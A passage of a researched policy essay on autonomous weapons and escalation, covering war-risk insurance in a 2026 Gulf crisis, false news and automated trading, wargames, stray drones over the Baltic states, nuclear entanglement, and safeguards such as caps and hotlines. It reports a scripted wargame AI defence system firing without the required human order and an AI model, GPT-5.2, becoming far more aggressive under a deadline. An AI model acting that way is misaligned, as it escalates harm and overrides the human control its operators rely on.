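Ordinary ship insurance excludes war, so shipowners buy separate cover for it. In peacetime this costs very little. The Lloyd’s Market Association (2026), a trade body for London insurers, compares it to insuring a family car for less than £1 a year. In return, insurers can give notice of cancellation when an area becomes dangerous and then offer the cover again at a higher price, as Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route* (2026) explains. An owner who wants to send a ship there pays an additional premium:

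additional premium = rate × value of the ship

At a war-risk insurance rate of 0.25%, the owner of a $100 million ship pays $250,000 for a voyage. If the rate rises to 1%, the voyage costs $750,000 more, even if nobody attacks the ship. For a large tanker carrying about two million barrels, the increase comes to about 38 cents a barrel.

Rates for the Strait of Hormuz rose far more than this in 2026. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies put the rate at 3% in the first week of the war, according to The Business Times' *Maritime insurance premiums surge as Iran conflict widens*. The later figures below come from PortNews' *Hormuz war-risk rates reach 6% as cover inquiries decline* (2026), The National's *War risk shipping premium surges again as tensions escalate* (2026) and MarineLink:

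| When | Quoted rate | Cost for a $100 million ship |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 0.25% | $250,000 |
| Early March 2026 | 3% | $3 million |
| Height of the crisis | Up to 10% | Up to $10 million |
| Just before attacks resumed in July | Under 2% | Under $2 million |
| 10 July | 2–6% | $2–6 million |
| 17 July | 3–10% | $3–10 million |
| Late September | 6–9% | $6–9 million |

These figures are quotes, and owners may pay much less because insurers give discounts to ships that make no claim. The cover usually lasts seven days, and insurers can review the price every 24 hours. A clash lasting only seconds between weapons could therefore make shipping more expensive by the next day.

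In early July, the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, complained that premiums still reflected the peak of the crisis. Insurers replied that ships were still under attack. Premiums had in fact fallen a long way, but they rose again when the attacks intensified.

The November figures also partly support insurers' prices. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that projectiles or other weapons hit 17 tankers in the strait between 1 and 26 November, or roughly one hit for every 50 crossings at around 32 US-assisted crossings a day. UA.News' *Freight and insurance in the Strait of Hormuz remain 10 times higher* puts the cost of insurance at that time at about ten times its pre-war level, which would suggest a rate of around 2.5%. That rate looks expensive if most damaged tankers survive, but not absurd when several very costly ships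 could be lost in the same week.

### Fewer ships, but not much less oil

Safety concerns, more than high premiums, kept ships away from the strait. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association in the first days of the war, 88% of the insurers that responded were still willing to cover ships against war damage. The association said that captains and owners were worried about their crews. Insurers have an interest in saying so, but S&P Global also attributed the lack of traffic to safety concerns, and people at two tanker companies told it that their firms had bought war cover. Cover could still be very expensive. One tanker's premium was $7.5 million, more than the $6.5 million its owner charged to carry the oil.

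Ships made about 32 assisted crossings of the Strait of Hormuz a day in late November, less than a quarter of the 2025 average, although some ships crossed without help. Oil exports fell much less. The main Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, about 80% of the pre-war level, according to HeadTopics' *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Disruptions and Iran's Naval Tactics*. About a third of this crude went by pipeline to ports outside the strait. Much of the rest left on tankers that sailed at night with their location systems off and transferred their cargo to other tankers in the Gulf of Oman.

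By then, the war was raising the cost of moving oil more than it was reducing the amount moved. The International Energy Agency put the cost of shipping crude from the Gulf to Asia at more than $37 a barrel in October, over five times the pre-war level, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IEA: Gulf Oil Shipping Costs Top $37 Per Barrel*. Insurance on the ship explains only part of this. At a 9% rate, the premium for a tanker carrying two million barrels is $4.50 a barrel if the ship is worth $100 million, and about $11 if it is worth $250 million. Chartering a tanker also cost at least $500,000 a day, and moving oil between ships added to the cost.

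These effects depend very little on how the weapons choose their targets. In July, Iranian cruise missiles hit two tankers from the United Arab Emirates and killed a sailor, according to The National. Insurers and shipowners would have reacted the same way to attacks by pilots, as they did during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, when attacks on tankers also pushed up premiums.

Autonomous weapons could add to shipping costs if insurers no longer expected them to spare neutral ships. Insurance prices in the Red Sea show how much ships save when insurers expect them to be spared. In September 2026, the Houthis, an Iran-aligned group in Yemen, had promised to attack only ships with links to Saudi Arabia. Tankers without such links typically paid 0.2–0.3% of their value for insurance, while Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu paid around 3%. For a $100 million ship, the difference is about $2.75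 million a voyage.

Insurers evidently took the promise seriously. They might not if the weapons themselves chose which ships to attack, especially where spoofing is common. One mistaken attack on a neutral tanker could then raise the price of insurance for every other neutral ship. This is speculative, but it is a more direct way for autonomy to raise costs than anything in the port attacks.

### False news and automated trading

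Damage and insurance affect trade over days or weeks, but news can move financial markets in seconds. The best-known example of false news about an attack moving markets is from 23 April 2013.

At 1:07 p.m. New York time, hackers used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index of large US companies began to fall at 1:08 and had lost about 145 points, or 1%, by 1:10. At the lowest point, the companies in the S&P 500 index were worth roughly $136 billion less than before the tweet. The agency's staff and the White House quickly said the report was false, and by 1:13 share prices had recovered almost completely. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

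Many commentators blamed programs that scan the news for words such as "explosion" and trade on them. Such programs very likely contributed, but a person who believed the tweet would also have had reason to sell. Other programs may have reacted only to the falling prices. Automation mainly added speed. If everyone had traded at human speed, the correction might have come before most people had sold anything. The $136 billion loss was temporary, although people who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them.

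A false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs had a much larger effect on 7 April 2025, though it did not concern an attack. US shares gained more than $2 trillion within about ten minutes, then lost most of that gain after the White House denied the report. People as well as machines spread the error, since television news had repeated the claim.

Both reports were easy to check because reporters work inside the White House and a spokesperson could say within minutes whether the president was hurt. A fight at sea between drones without radio links would be much harder to check. A government might need hours to find out whether its own weapons had fired first, and trading programs would buy and sell before then.

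### Could markets and weapons drive each other?

Trading programs could react to a clash before any government announced it. For example, a program could sell shares in shipping companies when AIS ship-tracking data showed tankers turning around near a naval base. If the data were spoofed, the program would be trading on an event that never happened. Falling prices could then trigger other automatic sales, as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

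Researchers would have difficulty separating the market effects of the fighting from those of the trading programs. They would need complete trading records, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the flash crash, and the exact times at which weapons fired and news reached traders.

Markets and weapons would form a feedback loop only if prices also influenced the weapons. Attack drones have no use for oil prices, but military planning software might use financial data if an army supplied it as an early sign of trouble. If a false report then caused a market crash, the software could treat the crash as the effect of a real attack and recommend a higher state of alert. Such a link is technically possible, but someone would have to build it, and a person could still reject the recommendation.

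Attacks and oil prices already affect each other in a slower cycle. Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the Baltic ports partly because the Iran war had raised the price of the oil that Russia sold through them, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WTOP. Strikes that keep oil off the market can raise the price further, making Russia's remaining exports more valuable and giving Ukraine another reason to attack. Each round takes days or weeks, and people decide whether to continue.

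The biggest price changes of 2026 can also be explained without automated trading. European gas prices rose by 68% within two days of the first strikes on Iran, according to Wickenden and Levi, as buyers faced the loss of supplies from Qatar. The price of Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, fell by more than 20% from its peak of $118 on 30 October as traders became less worried about a major escalation. Programs may have made some of these trades faster, but people trading without them would also have paid more for gas once supplies from Qatar were in doubt.

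## Effects on diplomacy when no person ordered the act

Traders can react to a clash without knowing what caused it, but a government choosing its response needs some idea of the cause. If an autonomous weapon attacks a ship, the ship's government sees the damage and perhaps finds wreckage. It then has to guess which of these explanations is right:

| Explanation | What happened | Who is mainly responsible |
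|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A commander chose this target | The weapon's owner |
| Permitted | The owner's rules let the weapon choose it | The owner, who may not have foreseen it |
| Fault | The weapon broke its owner's rules | The owner, for fielding an unreliable weapon |
| Interference | Someone jammed, spoofed or took over the weapon | Another party, perhaps even the victim |

The victim can be partly responsible because its own defences affect where a weapon lands. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned that drones knocked off target over Kyiv were striking whatever was nearby (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*). It may therefore be hard to tell from a hit on an apartment block what the Russian crew was aiming at.

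Governments usually look for patterns when judging whether an act was ordered. In September 2025 at least 21 Russian drones entered Poland, and Russia said they had been heading for Ukraine. Polish officials were convinced that the incursion was deliberate, because all 21 came from a different launch point than the drones that flew to Ukraine (Enikos' *Τι κρύβεται πίσω από την ρωσική παραβίαση του εναέριου χώρου της Εσθονίας*). The number of drones also seems to suggest an order, since 21 unrelated faults on one night would be very unlikely. But a fault shared by drones with identical software could also look like a planned attack, as could one transmitter diverting every drone within range.

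The weapon's owner can say it malfunctioned, but it would have the same reason to say so after a deliberate attack. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant describes a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution that put players in roughly this position. The players acted as Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They let their fleet switch on an AI defence system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests, on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship without that order and killed US soldiers. American politicians called for retaliation.

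The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show how likely one is. But Chinese leaders would have had great difficulty proving that they had neither ordered nor permitted the shot. CSIS concluded from its own wargames that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only once the two states are fighting.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tested what happens when both sides have such weapons, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominates East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives this account of the moves:

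| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| American players use a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI planning system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The US and Japan hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous | China only watches |
| China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port | The American players see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
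| China uses submarines, AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The US and Japan send anti-submarine forces, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft | The US and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

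When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Huh Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But the moves in the table suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much as speed, since blockades and submarine campaigns are slow. The American players could not work out what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk.

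The turning point was also a human decision, since the American and Japanese players chose to sink the submarine. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature", although her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. A player who makes weapons fully autonomous threatens the opponent with a response that politicians cannot stop if they lose their nerve. Cold War strategists compared this kind of threat to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

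The threat is hard to verify because an opponent can't see a software setting the way it could see a missing steering wheel, and has to take the owner's word for it. When the ships near the Senkakus went fully autonomous, China's inaction could have meant that the signal worked, that China ignored it, or that China had never planned to attack. A government that announces such a setting also gives up the excuse that nobody ordered a ship to fire, since the opponent can reasonably treat the setting as the order even if the ship fired by mistake.

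RAND expected the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and the most when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, the American and Japanese forces were closer to the first arrangement and China was closer to the second. The American and Japanese forces' restraint put them at a disadvantage, because China largely determined when the conflict escalated. This was a single game, and different players might have produced a different outcome.

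### Milder responses to the loss of a drone

In *Game of Drones* (2019), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that removing the crew from an aircraft can calm a crisis. In the autumn of 2017, he ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. In otherwise identical scenarios, four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

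Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, reports these results:

| Part of the team's plan or discussion | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Troops sent to recover wreckage or remains | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |
| Only diplomacy, shows of force or similar steps | 4 | 0 |
| Desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about where to bury the survivors, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off". The three teams that lost a crew were the only ones that chose strikes. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, random allocation would have produced this split only once in 35 times.

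A survey of 158 US military officers had a similar result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone cannot explain the difference.

Real governments have behaved similarly. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

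In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump pointed out that nobody had been on board and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack, which officials later said had reduced Iran's ability to target oil tankers. This was milder than an airstrike, but it extended the dispute into cyberspace.

The drone teams in the wargames also took the loss seriously, and most worried that doing nothing would look weak. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots within reach of the next missile.

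### Why both findings can be right

Lin-Greenberg changed what the attack destroyed, while RAND's game also changed who decided to attack. His Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft, and nothing in the scenario suggested that Katunia's missile had fired by itself. The evidence covers the possible combinations very unevenly:

| | The attack destroys a machine | The attack kills people |
|---|---|---|
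| **People decide to attack** | Lin-Greenberg's drone teams and Iran in 2019: no military strikes | Lin-Greenberg's other teams: strikes |
| **A machine decides, at least partly** | RAND's uncrewed ship and aircraft: the US and Japan sink a submarine | The Hoover wargame, where the script determined the outcome |

The two left-hand cells seem to contradict each other, because in both cases one side had lost only machines. But by the time they responded, the RAND players had already faced two attempted blockades and a sunken cargo ship, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response. The available targets also mattered, because the American and Japanese players had lost machines, but the Chinese submarine they could attack had a crew.

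The bottom-right cell matters most for autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment using a scenario in which a machine kills people by mistake and its owner says a fault caused it. One could use Lin-Greenberg's method and vary only the explanation.

Milder responses can also encourage more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that a government responds with a strike to 60% of attacks on its crewed aircraft but only 10% of attacks on its drones. Using drones would then reduce the total number of strikes only if opponents attacked them less than six times as often as crewed aircraft.

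RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation based on a game-theory model, finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost and increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. More drones could therefore lead to more clashes, even if each one is less likely to escalate.

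### Stray drones in the Baltic states and Finland

The closest real case involves Ukrainian drones that crossed into NATO countries on their way to Russian oil ports in 2026. On 23 March one came down in Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Two nights later another exploded in south-eastern Latvia, and at 3:43 a.m. a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga. Military Times reported that nobody was hurt and the plant's output was unaffected. On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland. Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one of the drones that crashed in Finland that month was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised (The Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026).

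Early reports sometimes named the wrong country. CBS News' *Estonia and Latvia say Russian drones hit their NATO territory* attributed the drones of 25 March to Russia and said Latvia's armed forces had described theirs as Russian. Estonia's security service then confirmed that the drone at the power station was Ukrainian.

The most serious political consequences came after two drones flew into Latvia from Russia on 7 May. Four empty tanks were damaged at an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. Within hours, Russia accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026).

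Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people on the ground. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said that drones must be shot down. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said Sprūds had lost her trust, and he resigned on 10 May (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine confirmed the same day that the drones were its own. Siliņa announced her own resignation on 14 May. The drones triggered the government's fall but do not fully explain it, because the ruling coalition was badly divided over national security.

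NATO aircraft then began shooting drones down. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 destroyed one over southern Estonia, and Estonia's defence minister said it had probably been heading for Russia (Associated Press' *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* (2026)). The same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone personnel were stationed at Latvian bases, and warned that it knew where Latvia's "decision-making centers" were. The next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent Lithuania's president and prime minister to shelters, according to Mediafax's *Atacurile cu drone creează tensiuni în Țările Baltice*.

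The incidents continued into the autumn:

- On 14 August an Italian Eurofighter shot down a drone over an unpopulated part of Latvia (LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*).
- On the night of 10–11 November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia, as Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report. NATO jets found one near Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, and held fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and the remains of one of their missiles landed in northern Lithuania (Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026)).
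- On 27 November Latvia launched an interceptor drone of its own, alongside NATO jets, after an unidentified drone briefly crossed the border (Vesti.bg's *Латвия и Естония издадоха предупреждения за въздушна заплаха заради дронове* (2026)).

### How much of this was automatic

People in Ukraine chose the targets and launched the drones, but many long-range models then fly without an operator. According to a BBC Russian Service analysis republished in bb.lv's *Заблудились или были перенаправлены?* (2026), a drone follows a programmed route, mostly by measuring its own movements, and occasionally checks its position against satellite signals. If the two differ greatly, its software may reject the satellite signal as false. Some models also lock on to a target by themselves at the end of the flight.

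This last function may explain what happened in Rēzekne. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for uncrewed systems, pointed out that both drones had hit the same place (European Pravda, *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit*, 2026). He suggested that their software had been searching for oil tanks and had found some in Latvia by mistake. UNIAN's *Українські дрони могли помилково атакувати нафтобазу в Латвії через ШІ* notes that a jammed drone would not detect that it was over Latvia.

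If Kairišs is right, the drones' software chose a target in a friendly country that no person had ordered them to attack. But Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian officials have no direct confirmation. Two drones with the same destination and the same false position could also have come down close together without any target recognition. Hitting an oil depot would then be quite a coincidence, so his explanation seems plausible.

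Less is known about the Russian side. The BBC analysis names several jamming systems that could have affected the drones, but does not establish whether crews or software decided when to transmit. The Baltic incidents were therefore at most partly automated exchanges. A jammer affected a drone, and the drone's software responded, but neither side's machines escalated.

### Did Russia redirect the drones on purpose?

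Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" the Ukrainian drones that hit Latvia. Antena 3's *Drona ucraineană doborâtă de un pilot român arată o nouă problemă* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister also called the redirection deliberate. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet, but Sybiha offered no technical evidence and had an obvious interest in blaming Russia for the damage.

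Marek Kohv, an Estonian security analyst who has seen some of the wreckage, doubts that Russia steered the drones. He told the BBC that Russia mostly seems to jam satellite signals, and that steering a drone with false signals is harder and possible only for a very short time. Some drones came down in random places, which does not suggest that anyone was guiding them. The Ukrainian presidential adviser whom Stanovych cites says that electronic warfare cannot redirect Russia's drones over Kyiv. This weakens his own government's argument, although the Ukrainian drones may be less protected against it.

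Drones can also stray without anyone redirecting them. A heading error of one degree puts a drone about 17 km off course after 1,000 km, so a drone flying along the border could end up in Rēzekne with an error of two or three degrees. The drone that landed in southern Lithuania, about 350 km from the nearest part of Russia's Pskov region, would have had to be around 20 degrees off course, so something more serious must have gone wrong with its navigation.

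Recordings of the signals, the drones' routes and data from the wreckage could show whether Russia deliberately steered the drones into NATO countries, but nobody has published a full set. On the current evidence, Russian interference probably caused many of the incursions, but deliberate steering is unproven. Russia may have jammed the drones to protect its ports, noticed where some of them went and seen no reason to stop. It would then have permitted the result without ordering it, in the terms of the first table.

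### Why no military escalation followed

Ukraine, a friend of the Baltic states, admitted that the drones were its own, apologised and offered to send experts. By May it was in daily contact with Baltic governments. Estonian officials blamed the war, and therefore Russia, whether or not Russia had steered the drones. After the March incidents, none of the three Baltic governments signalled that it would invoke NATO's Article 4, which provides for consultations, or Article 5, which covers collective defence.

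Estonia had reacted differently in September 2025, requesting consultations under NATO's Article 4 after three crewed Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in its airspace. The Baltic case is therefore encouraging about how friendly states respond to each other, but it is weak evidence of how rivals would, because they have less reason to believe each other's explanations.

Luck also helped. Höller attributes the absence of deaths mostly to luck, and wargames by RAND and Lin-Greenberg suggest that deaths would have changed the reaction. A drone that hit a full oil tank or a block of flats in Rēzekne would have had the same intention behind it as the ones that hit empty tanks.

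Human judgement mattered in at least two ways, one of which was caution about firing. The NATO jets over Latvia could attack only if a pilot had identified the target by sight and there was no danger to civilians, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*. Estonia's military commander, Andrus Merilo, said that his forces could not fire near the border if there was any risk of the effects reaching Russia. Software could follow both rules fairly easily, except for the visual identification.

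The Baltic governments waited to find out whose drones had arrived from Russia on 25 March and 7 May. They had hours or days to examine wreckage and to notice that Ukraine had been attacking nearby ports on the same nights. An automatic rule that treated anything arriving from Russia as Russian would have blamed the wrong country both times. None of these governments is known to have considered an automatic response against Russia, so the two cases show only what such a response would have got wrong.

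Russia also held back militarily, but it made threats and used the incidents to argue that Ukraine endangers its own allies. Former president Dmitry Medvedev mockingly suggested that the Baltic states invoke Article 5 against Kyiv. Opponents also had some practical contact. Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Lithuania about the drones that approached on 20 May.

Repeated accidents could still make a deliberate attack easier to disguise. By August, Russia's northern neighbours were tightening security around dams and power plants for fear that Russia would attack them with Ukrainian drones. The BBC analysis dismisses a related theory that Russia had repaired and relaunched crashed drones, because their serial numbers would expose this. But investigators would need time to find and check those numbers, and the first public accusations could come much sooner.

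### Conventional attacks that touch nuclear forces

Mistakes about intent are most dangerous when an attack affects nuclear weapons or the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls the ties between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. His 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* argues that vulnerable command-and-control systems raise the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. Many of these systems serve both kinds of force. For example, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, mentions American radars in Japan that also help defend the US homeland against missiles.

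Suppose China attacks one of these radars so that its conventional missiles can reach nearby air bases. The United States also loses part of its defence against nuclear missiles, and has to consider whether China is preparing a nuclear attack. It may put its nuclear forces on higher alert as a precaution. China sees the alert but not the reasoning behind it, and may do the same. An attack with a limited conventional purpose would then have moved both governments closer to nuclear war.

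An autonomous weapon could start this sequence without anyone having chosen the radar as a target. The radar-homing seekers on some of Russia's Geran-2 drones can locate a transmitter but cannot determine whether it has a nuclear role. A list of forbidden targets would help only if the designers knew which radars have such a role. Even with that list, spoofing could give a drone the wrong position, as is suspected to have happened in Rēzekne.

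Missiles create a similar ambiguity because some can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China has such missiles, and Russia has fired nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles with conventional payloads at Ukraine. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation researcher quoted in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, imagines the United States trying to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, so planning software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The change makes military sense, but according to the article, it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

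That may be slightly too dramatic. Even a hypersonic weapon needs about three minutes to cover 100 miles at the speed Tousley gave, although detecting it could take much of that time. A government that plans to absorb a first strike before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union did, can also wait. Acton raises a different problem. If AI helped the United States win a conventional war over Taiwan very quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons early, even if it had understood every American move correctly.

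## Ways to interrupt the exchange

An exchange between two automated forces can continue only while the weapons keep responding, stay within reach of each other and have governments willing to let the fighting go on. Measures to stop it act at different points, and a government can adopt some of them without its opponent's agreement:

| Where it acts | Measure | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
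| Inside the weapon | Caps on response, limits on area and time, human approval for new kinds of target | Yes, at some military cost |
| Between weapons | Separation zones | Partly, by pulling its own weapons back |
| Between weapons | Automatic pauses | Yes, but the opponent can take advantage |
| Between governments | Hotlines and incident agreements | No |
| In law | A treaty | No, though a government can follow the rules before others do |

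### Inside the weapon

In the two-rule model, A can lower its own multiplier, but it doesn't know how far because it doesn't know B's. A fixed ceiling on A's response avoids this problem, because the exchange then stops growing whatever B's multiplier is. If A's software never answers with more than 20 drones at a time and B answers with 1.1 times what it receives, B sends 22 and the exchange continues at that level.

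Limiting the total number of drones the software may commit is more effective. In the earlier example, each side had 500 drones and A ran out after about 36 seconds. If A's software may commit only 100 drones before it needs a new order, it stops after about 24 seconds, when each side still has around 400. It then has to wait for the supervisor, who doesn't need to react any faster than before.

The case for caps so far rests only on arithmetic, and an opponent who learns the cap can exploit it. Russia already sends cheap decoys alongside its Shahed drones. Enough decoys could make a defender reach its cap just before the real attack.

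Time limits are an older method. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. In September 2022, a drifting mine still damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea, either because it had no such mechanism or because the mechanism had failed. A drone's time limit is more dependable because its battery or fuel runs out.

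Limits on where a weapon may attack are easier to defeat because they depend on the weapon locating itself correctly. A ban on attacking anything in Latvia would not have protected the oil depot in Rēzekne from a drone whose software wrongly calculated that it was over Russia.

Requiring human approval for new kinds of target would let an interceptor attack drones by itself, but a person would have to approve an attack on anything with a crew. This would protect the threshold that mattered most in the wargames, the first deaths. The safeguard fails if the weapon mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, and it needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. The software must therefore hold fire when no reply arrives, and the weapon's owner must accept that jamming will sometimes save an enemy aircraft.

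The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The rule would protect civilians well but do less to prevent escalation, because it would still allow attacks on early-warning radars, which are among the most dangerous targets.

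### Between weapons

#### Separation zones

A separation zone provides time to interrupt an exchange, but how much depends on the speed of the weapons crossing it. A drone flying at 400 km/h, like Russia's newer jet-powered models, takes 90 seconds to cross 10 km, while a missile flying at one kilometre per second takes 10 seconds.

In 2018 North and South Korea set up a buffer zone by agreeing to keep drones at least 10 km from the line between them in the west and 15 km in the east. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the line, and one reached the edge of the restricted airspace around the president's office in Seoul. South Korea responded by sending its own drones into the North. The exchange went no further, but people rather than autonomous systems decided on each step. South Korea suspended its part of the no-fly agreement in November 2023 after the North launched a spy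 satellite, and the North then abandoned the whole accord.

The zone therefore didn't prevent a deliberate crossing or outlast the political relationship that produced it, though it could prevent accidental encounters while it lasted. Once a war has begun, as in Ukraine, the two sides have no empty strip left to agree on.

#### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an automated process when a set limit is reached. Stock exchanges have the most experience with circuit breakers, with mixed results.

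The five-second pause of 2010 stopped the fall in the E-mini. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the main US share index fell by 7% on four days, and each time the exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes. The index never reached the next threshold, a 13% fall, although it closed almost 12% down on 16 March. The pauses may have prevented disorder, but investors with good reason to sell kept selling afterwards.

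China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% in the early afternoon and 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the whole trading day, including the pause, lasted less than half an hour. That evening the authorities suspended the rule.

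China's securities regulator said the circuit breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good, and blamed a "magnet effect". Investors who see the limit approaching fear that they will be unable to sell once the market closes, so they sell immediately, which pushes the price to the limit. The two thresholds were also so close together that after the first halt, investors expected the second. Shares were also falling for other reasons, including weak economic data and a declining currency, so nobody can say how much of the selling the circuit breaker caused.

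A pause between weapons could have the same flaw. If both sides know that firing will stop after 60 seconds, each has a reason to fire as much as possible before then. GPT-5.2 behaved somewhat like this in Payne's games, becoming far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A hidden or slightly random trigger for the pause would be harder to anticipate, but an opponent can't rely on a pause it doesn't know about.

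No outside body can stop both sides' weapons, so each enemy would have to stop its own. In the two-rule model, though, only one side has to stop. B's fire is a multiple of A's, so if A fires nothing, B fires nothing either and the exchange ends. This works only if B's weapons are responding to A's fire. If B is carrying out a planned attack, A has stopped defending itself, and in the first minute A has little chance of telling whether B is responding or attacking as planned.

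### Between governments

#### Hotlines

A call between leaders cannot interrupt a fight that lasts less than a minute, but it can affect what they do in the hours afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that he was sending carrier aircraft to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet Union would have seen American warplanes heading, unexplained, towards a war between its allies and Israel.

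A hotline can interrupt an exchange only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused a call from the US defence secretary. This is a discouraging precedent because the balloon was an uncrewed aircraft.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls these "super intelligence" incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports plans for a memorandum on military crisis communications. The channel had no start date, and InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that neither government had defined which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. These details matter because a government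 whose drone sank a ship by mistake would need to send more than an assurance to convince the other side that it was an accident.

#### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

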